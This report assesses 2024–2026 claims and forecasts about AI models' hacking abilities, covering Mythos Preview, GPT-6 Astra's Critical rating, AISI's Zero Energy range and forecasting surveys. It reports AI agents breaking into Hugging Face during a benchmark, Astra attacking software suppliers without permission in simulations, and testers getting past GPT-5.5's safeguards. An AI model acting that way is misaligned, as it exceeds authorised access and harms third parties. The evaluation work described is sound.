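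Exaggerated ability is the weakest of these explanations. The outside tests and the Firefox fixes count against it, as does evidence from inside Microsoft. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a recording of a mid-May staff meeting at which an engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's hype. A manager answered "Yes" and said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix what it was finding. The manager was speaking to colleagues who had to do that work, so the answer is more credible than a public endorsement.

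People exaggerated what AI's ability to find flaws would lead to. As Elze pointed out, a flaw is useful to an attacker only if reaching it is worth the effort. Many flaws help only someone who is already inside the network, and others are too unreliable to use outside a laboratory. A model can therefore find thousands of real flaws but give criminals far fewer new ways to break in.

Safeguards probably stopped some people, particularly those with little skill or patience. They probably did little to stop determined attackers, because AISI's researchers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Small open models, which anyone can run without a company monitoring their use, could also help with parts of an attack.

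Restricted access probably mattered more, because in the spring it kept the model that was best at building exploits away from most attackers. Even the organisations with access needed a lot of computing power and a good scaffold. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, told Reuters that using the model without a scaffold was like driving a Formula One car after only ever riding a bike. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected those obstacles to disappear "pretty quickly". The restriction also kept most of the unfixed flaws Anthropic had found secret, so attackers would have had to find them themselves. But anyone with the money could have used GPT-5.5 to attack weaker targets.

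The best-supported explanation is that attackers already had easier methods. Rapid7's *Signals you can't ignore* attributes nearly half of the incidents the firm investigated to valid accounts with missing or weak multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. A gang that can buy a working password has little reason to pay for a new exploit. Kaiser noted that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. Recorded Future (2026) found that most visible uses of AI in the first half of the year improved existing attack methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations.

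These attackers were slow to change methods but quick to exploit newly published flaws. Elze gives the older example of criminals who for years stole card details from American shops in much the same way, by getting into the network and copying the data from the memory of the tills. They moved on when chip cards and better encryption made the theft less profitable. By the same reasoning, attackers will switch to AI-built exploits when those become cheaper than stolen passwords, or when defenders make stolen passwords much less useful.

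Google reported in November that some hackers had begun "moving beyond basic prompting" and were using AI agents to take security fixes apart, find the flaws they repaired, and attack machines that hadn't installed the fixes.

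## Forecasts and trend lines that were overtaken

People who expected a wave of AI-driven attacks in 2026 mostly overestimated how big it would be and how soon it would come. Most forecasts of how good AI models would become at hacking were too low, and many of those forecasts came from people who weren't selling a model.

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and explains how it estimates the pace of improvement. In May 2026, it published two estimates of that pace, made in November and February, and reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both.

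### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI measures the length of each task in its set of short hacking exercises by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. The exercises test skills such as breaking into web applications and working out what a program does without its source code. Of the 70 exercises AISI used in a later comparison, 18 were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight were meant for people with ten or more years in the field.

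AISI then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Models generally do worse on longer tasks, and the 80% time horizon is the task length at which AISI estimates a model's success rate falls to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI estimates the pace by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Leaving out any one model would have moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster pace didn't depend on a single release.

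### From 16 minutes to eight hours

Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Six months of growth from 16 minutes gives:

- 16 × 2^(6/8) ≈ 27 minutes at the November rate
- 16 × 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 39 minutes at the February rate

Yet Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within the same token limit. A horizon of 16 minutes has to double almost five times to reach eight hours, which would take about 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate.

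This comparison somewhat exaggerates the miss, because Sonnet 4.5 is one model, not a point on AISI's fitted curve, and AISI later described it as below the frontier in hacking. But even starting from four times its horizon, six months of growth at the faster rate would have led to a horizon of only about two and a half hours.

Six tasks are also too few to measure Mythos Preview's horizon precisely. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of this length would still solve six random ones about one time in twenty. The task lengths could be wrong too, because AISI had timed few people on these six. If the experts' estimates were twice the true lengths, the tasks would still take four hours or more, at least six times the 39 minutes.

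The token limit probably makes the jump look smaller than it is, because AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget. But if AISI removes the limit, it can't calculate a horizon for the best models. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, and these models solve nearly all of AISI's tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours.

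AISI wrote that the fitted curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and in May it couldn't tell whether the two new models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* called the two models' results some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since testing began.

### Other people's trend lines

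Eight months before AISI's February figure, the independent researcher Peters (2025) had estimated a pace close to it. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters ran models on five hacking benchmarks and found that horizons were doubling about every five months. The best models then had a horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate. Peters described the work as a rough research note written mainly to learn.

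The estimated pace was about right, but the starting level may have been much too low. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, close to the original estimate of five. At the original pace, a horizon of six minutes in June 2025 would reach about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus tested models from that month with a budget of two million tokens and found a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Progress doesn't explain all of this tenfold gap, because Lyptus used different tasks and had ten security professionals take part. Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the original tests had allowed only one attempt per task.

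*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to forecast scores on Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles. It started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site calculates chess-style ratings from these choices, and the best models' ratings had been rising in a nearly straight line. The paper extended that line, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into Cybench scores.

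The researchers forecast a Cybench score for January 2026 of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available one. The best score by the end of 2025 was 82%, 16 percentage points above the higher forecast. That miss was large but not extraordinary, since the method's typical error for leading models was about 10 points when the researchers tested it on past results from six general benchmarks. They had warned that the method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

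Although the same method was too conservative in some cases, its forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software. It forecast 87% with good scaffolds, and the actual figure was about 81%.

Experiments with people became outdated just as quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which participants had eight hours to solve capture-the-flag tasks with help from chatbots running the best models of August 2025. Novices found the harder tasks very difficult, and so did technical users, some of whom had a security background. By the time RAND wrote up the work, people with no security expertise could solve all of them with an agent such as Claude Code, which can run commands itself. The models had improved, but the change from chatbot to agent may have mattered as much.

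### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the best benchmark scores of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later compared the median forecasts with the results:

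| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The hacking forecast had the largest error. The median forecaster expected the best model to solve about 25 of the 40 puzzles, but it solved about 33.

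Some of the forecasting error was the organisers' fault. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that AISI's American counterpart had already measured 45%. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points, which would have given 72% if added to 45%, so the wrong starting figure could account for about half of the error.

Epoch AI also read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some wrote only that the benchmark looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Many thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. That was a reasonable guess about incentives, but by 2026 Anthropic was launching a model with its hacking results as the main news.

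Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 usable ranges contained it, compared with 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Many people whose Cybench forecasts were wrong had therefore still allowed for a score as high as 82%.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a copy of the question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, with a last estimate of 82.6%. That is almost exactly right, but only nine people took part, and they may have made their estimates late in the year, when the answer was mostly known.

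A successor survey closed on 25 January 2026, more than two months before the Mythos announcement. It covers all of 2026, so nobody can fully score it until the year ends.

### Whether experts did better

The best recorded forecast for Cybench came from Dean (2025), who expected very fast progress in general. In *Security Forecast*, Dean predicted 80% by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. Dean also helped run the AI Digest survey and works at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over most AI research. The forecast was probably still a little low, because it counted unreleased models and allowed ten tries at each puzzle, while public scores are normally based on one.

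Dean's colleagues also did well on Cybench in the AI Digest survey. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Anyone who expects fast progress on every benchmark will seem to have forecast well on the one that rises fastest. Across the survey's benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later.

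Professional experience doesn't seem to have helped forecasters much either. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the 80% time horizon on software tasks, as measured by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

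On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that this was already close to the experts' figure with more than seven months of the year left.

These forecasts were low even compared with the existing trend. AISI calculated from METR's results that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April would become about six hours by the end of December. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, so they expected a marked slowdown. A forecast made in April by extending AISI's hacking trend would also have been too low, but by less than one that assumed the trend would slow.

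An earlier survey had a similar result for difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on one benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, but the benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

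Forecasters sometimes overestimated AI's general progress. On Metaculus, 143 people expected the highest score on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability to be 164 points by 30 April 2026, and it was 159. During 2025, several of the *AI 2027* forecasters pushed back their dates for AI that could outperform the best human programmers, partly because progress had been slightly slower than they expected. But in April 2026, two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*. One reason was that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 months as they had assumed.

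### How long rivals would need

Anthropic also underestimated how quickly other developers would catch up. When it announced Mythos Preview, it expected them to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios. Just over three weeks later, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, but only as its early checkpoint, so Anthropic's estimate was less wrong than it first seemed. Since a company may be tempted to exaggerate its lead, outsiders had reason to suspect that 18 months was too long.

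Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also been catching up with closed models faster. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between the best open-weight and closed models. By July 2026, the gap was 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February. On AISI's simulated networks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

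### Bets on attacks and on AI-found flaws

Forecasts of harm have a different record. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, the 32 forecasters gave a 35% chance that a major attack would make important use of a language model before 30 September 2024. It didn't happen, though one such result can't show that 35% was too high. A similar Metaculus question from 2023, which ran to the end of 2024, closed at 0.4%, but a low forecast required little foresight with so little time left.

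dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked about a much worse event, a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen either.

A later question covered the first twelve weeks after the Mythos announcement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened a month after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, which it cites. An attack would count if a state-backed group made substantial use of AI and disrupted essential services in a G20 country before 1 July 2026, and a two-hour outage could be enough. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was a 4% chance, and the question resolved as no.

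The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

Forecasting sites seem to have had few questions about AI finding unknown flaws. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* is about whether a CVE record will credit an AI agent with such a discovery by the end of 2026. The person who wrote it thought this was about 55% likely, and a few traders moved the market's probability to 90%. The FreeBSD flaw seems to qualify. Because one flaw is enough, the probability doesn't show how many the traders expected.

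## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and the test that was meant to last

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's scale. Outside support for the rating came three months later from a test on a simulated network, which AISI had expected AI models to keep failing for much longer.

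### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI published its scale, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and later revised it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, quotes the rule for High, the level below Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with fairly strong defences) or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

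A model is Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, starting from nothing more than a broad goal, it can plan "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish. The first condition needs evidence from many products, while a few successful attacks on well-defended networks might satisfy the second. OpenAI has a lot of room to interpret words such as "many" and "hardened".

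OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires that a model rated High not be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

### From a precaution to a claim

OpenAI started preparing for models rated High before it said any model had reached that level. In December 2025, it was planning "as though" each new model could be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on its capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it "treated as" High. That wording let it apply the safeguards without claiming proof that the model met the threshold, so it was a fairly weak claim about ability.

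The first warning about Astra was also cautious. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that by 1 September the company believed Astra met the Critical rating.

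OpenAI had reasons both to give this rating and to avoid it. A Critical model attracts attention, and OpenAI sells security products. But the company had to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and it was still dealing with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which its agents had carried out while they were supposed to be taking the *ExploitGym* benchmark. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company released Astra two days after the announcement, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users.

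### The perfect score and the zero-days

The most quoted evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the spring, Mythos Preview had exploited 18 of them to run its own code. Astra's score means it did this with all 41, though OpenAI took the best of five tries and Lee and Brumley had allowed three.

OpenAI warned in the system card that Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but ran its own code by exploiting a different published flaw it recalled.

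To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical post on a company blog, gives Astra's score on the new version as 39.0% and treats the gap from 100% as a measure of how little the perfect score was worth. Astra's memory of the older flaws probably explains part of the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra still did much better on the same 20 flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

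The post also treats Astra's 42.4% on *ExploitGym* as a sign of its limits, but the score is better than it looks because many of the benchmark's flaws may not be exploitable. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws in an earlier, slightly larger set allow an attacker to run code. If the same share applies to the current set, Astra exploited roughly 61–71% of the exploitable flaws.

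Memorization is less likely to explain the results of a smaller test. OpenAI gave the models 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. However, OpenAI chose the targets and ran the test itself, so outsiders can't check it.

The evidence closest to the Critical threshold came from two long attacks on real products, a browser and an operating system. Up to 64 copies of Astra worked together, with access to the products' source code, ordinary research tools and the web. Experts monitored the attacks for safety and checked the results, but couldn't suggest ideas or steer the work.

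Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran its own code after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI's accounts of these tests differ a little. The 1 September announcement leaves out the weaker version of the browser. It also describes Astra combining several flaws to take over the operating system, whereas the system card, published two days later, describes an attack that used one. Neither difference changes the outcome, but the announcement makes Astra look slightly more impressive. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the findings to "expert-led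 testing", which might suggest outside experts, but the testers were OpenAI's own staff.

Two products fall short of "many" critical systems, and OpenAI withheld their names because people might still be running unpatched copies. In September, outsiders therefore had good reason to think Astra could do this kind of work, but much less reason to think it could do it across most well-protected software.

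### What outsiders knew in September

No outside organisation seems to have endorsed the Critical rating when Astra came out. AISI tested the model before release, but its contribution to the system card was about how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. AISI separately found that Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations, but that finding was more about the model's conduct than the limits of its ability. Gooding put that finding, rather than OpenAI's perfect score, in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

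It would be wrong, though, to say that nobody outside had tested Astra's hacking. The security firm Irregular had, working with OpenAI, and a summary of its results appeared in the system card. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The breakdown comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

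| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many steps | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

This was good outside evidence of a jump in hacking ability, and Astra also found and exploited zero-days in widely used products. But Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and both conditions for a Critical rating depend on hardened targets. Irregular had thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, so it had little reason to play down Astra's abilities.

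The failures on Elite challenges are weaker evidence than they seem. Only seven challenges were rated Elite, and a model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions weren't very accurate, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. OpenAI's staff and Irregular may have allowed different amounts of effort, or meant different things by "hardened". One of Irregular's successful attacks was on a browser with part of its sandbox switched off, while OpenAI reported that Astra had beaten the official release of a browser.

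### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI planted no weak route for models to find in Zero Energy, although its earlier simulated networks had contained one.

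*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's corporate, management and research systems are in separate Windows networks. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The models began on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. Their goal was to get administrative control of the research systems, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it.

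| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, took a little over a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

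GPT-6.2 Astra beat this network in all twelve runs, which shows that it could do so reliably. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably at least that high. But because every run used the same network, the results don't show how many other well-defended networks the model could beat.

The press mostly reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) put that time in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, though the typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the test, but as Thesis9 points out, the useful comparison would be with human attackers.

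AISI was more interested in how the models had got in. The models formed theories about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and hadn't seen it before in its ranges. This bears directly on the second condition for Critical, which requires "novel strategies".

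### What the range left out

AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, which makes a large difference. On OpenAI's test of requests to build demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for approved security users. A customer therefore can't simply repeat the Zero Energy result, though people may find ways around the safeguards, as AISI did with GPT-5.5.

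The network also lacked a security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, though it had automatic protection. In Irregular's tests, avoiding detection was the skill in which Astra had barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a range with active defenders might have shown a smaller improvement.

The range was also easier than AISI had intended, because an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI said they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weak evidence that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

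The network was weaker than a well-run real one in other ways. Zorz reports that AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could help or hurt an attacker, since a bigger, messier network has more ways in but takes longer to explore.

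SpecterOps helped to build the test and announced in June that it was joining OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme (SpecterOps, 2026). This raises a question about the independence of a test that OpenAI's models have passed. There is no sign that the partnership made the range easier, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed it. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unknown whether other developers' models would do as well.

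### How far the result supports the rating

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, specifically the condition that a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. That reading is reasonable, because the models were given only a goal and worked out their own methods, and the network followed much of the standard security advice. Someone with a stricter idea of "hardened" could object that a network with no defenders, some protections turned off and a faulty router doesn't qualify.

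The result provides little evidence on the other condition, zero-days in many critical systems. The best evidence for that is still OpenAI's own attacks on two products and Irregular's mixed results. This gap undermines OpenAI's broader claim in its announcement that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", but not the rating, which requires a model to meet only one condition.

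The result surprised AISI. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, in a post quoted by Constantin. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described the institute as caught off guard by the speed of progress. AISI had already raised its forecasts several times that year and saw no evidence of a slowdown. Its surprise is useful evidence because the people who designed the defences had no product to promote and had a good idea of how hard the test should be. But the router error may explain some of the surprise, since their prediction assumed a network without it. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview finished in April.

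### Three months of waiting

People who believed OpenAI on 1 September were mostly right about what Astra could do. Their most likely mistakes were taking the perfect ExploitBench score at face value and assuming that any subscriber could use the abilities OpenAI had described. If they responded by installing fixes faster and limiting what each account could access, the work was still useful because those measures also stop ordinary attacks.

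People who waited for outside confirmation lost three months of preparation. By the time the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their risks, the model OpenAI had announced in September was no longer its best. Critical ability had also reached Sol, OpenAI's lower-cost alternative to Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol as High on 22 September, but by 17 November it rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical.

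The delay probably did little immediate harm, since safeguards kept most attackers from using Astra's full abilities. It matters more for preparing for open-weight models, which anyone can run without those safeguards. If such models catch up with Astra in four to seven months, the gap AISI measured in July, people who waited three months lost 43% to 75% of their time to prepare. Catching up could take longer after a jump this large.

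Taking inexpensive precautions without waiting for the rating was also a cautious choice. By 3 September, the system card included results from Irregular, an outside firm, showing that Astra had solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor. Those results left the Critical label in doubt, but they were enough to justify such precautions.

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range. If it had waited for OpenAI's announcement before starting, it would still have been working on the range in December.

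## How the claims scored, and why doubters and believers both erred

Claims about what AI models could do have fared better than claims about what would happen as a result, mainly because outsiders could settle more of them. The table gives a verdict on each of the eight cases. "Open" means outsiders haven't been able to check the claim or the evidence doesn't yet settle it.

| Claim | Independent evidence | Ability | Jump | Consequences |
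|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2 for fear of misleading text and spam | By November 2019 | Held up for writing; no claim about hacking | No claim about hacking | Open |
| April 2024: Illinois researchers report that a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws | Later in 2024, from a critic who lacked the logs | Open, because the agent may have copied published exploits | Open | No forecast |
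| April 2024: Meta finds models bad at exploiting flaws and unlikely to disrupt security | About two months later | Understated | No claim | Undisputed for those models |
| November 2025: Anthropic reports a spying campaign in which Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | None on the intrusions; Google reported similar activity from February 2026 | Open | Open | Open, though the intrusions probably happened |
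| November 2025 and February 2026: AISI estimates that hacking time horizons double every 8 months, then every 4.7 | April and May 2026, from AISI's own tests | No claim | Understated, though AISI hadn't offered a forecast | No claim |
| April 2026: Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in every major system, far better than older models | Later in April for network attacks, May for exploits, and over several months for bugs | Held up where outsiders could test it | Held up for building exploits; open for finding flaws | Open |
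| Spring 2026: KnowBe4 predicts over 100,000 new flaws, mostly zero-days, and faster attacks | July to November 2026 | No claim | No claim | Right about the number, roughly right about speed, too high on zero-days |
| September 2026: OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | Two days later from Irregular, about three months later from AISI | Held up on one condition for the rating; open on the other | Held up | Open |

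Six of the cases include a claim about ability. Three of those claims held up at least in part, Meta's was too low, and two are unresolved. None has proved too high in its main point. Six cases also include a claim about consequences. Four of those are unresolved, KnowBe4's was only partly right, and nobody disputed Meta's forecast that weak models would do little damage.

An open verdict doesn't mean that a warning was wrong. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI released Astra with safeguards that block most hacking. The companies had warned about how people might use these models, but these limits meant the warnings were never tested directly.

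Eight cases is also a very small sample, and all eight are famous. People are more likely to remember an announcement that alarmed governments than one that was discredited within a week. In 2024, Anthropic's security chief praised its Opus model for finding a complex vulnerability that the model seems to have invented. The paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI didn't hold up under scrutiny either. Including these two cases would add one overstated claim about ability and one about consequences. Even if the famous cases were a fair sample, three sound claims out of three would be weak evidence, because that would still happen about 6% of the time if only 40% of such claims were sound.

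OpenAI and Anthropic made half of the eight claims, including every warning from a developer about its own model, so the pattern may reflect how these two companies write announcements. Google was much more modest when its agent found a real flaw in SQLite, calling the work highly experimental.

### Who held the evidence

Project Zero could correct Meta's low scores within about two months because it could run the same tests on GPT-4 with better tools, without needing anyone's logs. But the best evidence about the GTG-1002 campaign is in Anthropic's own records, and a year later outsiders still can't say how much of the work Claude did.

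The evidence on Mythos Preview was spread across more groups. AISI and XBOW had access to the model, Mozilla and curl could judge the bugs it found in their code, and Anthropic held the details of the unfixed flaws. As a result, the verdicts were mixed and arrived at different times. AISI's first results came from a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners were using, so the earliest evidence wasn't the best.

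Testers and forecasters tended to underestimate AI hacking ability. Most overestimates came from people who exaggerated claims when repeating them, although Anthropic had to correct its own figure for how fast the spies' requests arrived.

### What October added

VulnCheck's figures on exploited flaws end in June, and the autumn was worse. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, the web programming language. One could let an attacker take over a website's server. The PHP team planned to publish a fix on 21 October, but the news got out more than six hours early. The Internet Archive went offline for repairs, the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several smaller sites shut down until they could install the fix.

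Amazon reported attacks starting on 17 October, four days before the planned announcement, so attackers were using the flaw before site owners could install a fix. Attacks of this kind had not become more common in the first half of the year. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI to find the flaw. Dan Lorenc, who helped to test the fixes, wrote that his team found it in one night by giving a frontier model a very basic prompt, though he already knew something serious was coming in PHP. But the bug was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024 without realising how much it mattered, so an attacker could have known about it for some time.

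Mowshowitz had written in April that a model like Mythos in attackers' hands "would be chaos". He compared the PHP episode with the year-2000 date bug, which could have done great damage if people hadn't worked to prevent it. The comparison is fair, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because little damage could mean either that the danger was small or that the repairs were good.

Lambert (2026), on the other side, also had second thoughts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April for anyone to download. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he thought had reached Mythos's level. It had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

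A month is a short test, since attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication. By 30 October, people were calling the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert didn't read much into the theft, because hackers have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years. He still largely stood by his earlier post but admitted to being "nervous about it". He expected a costly change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and he wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word for that.

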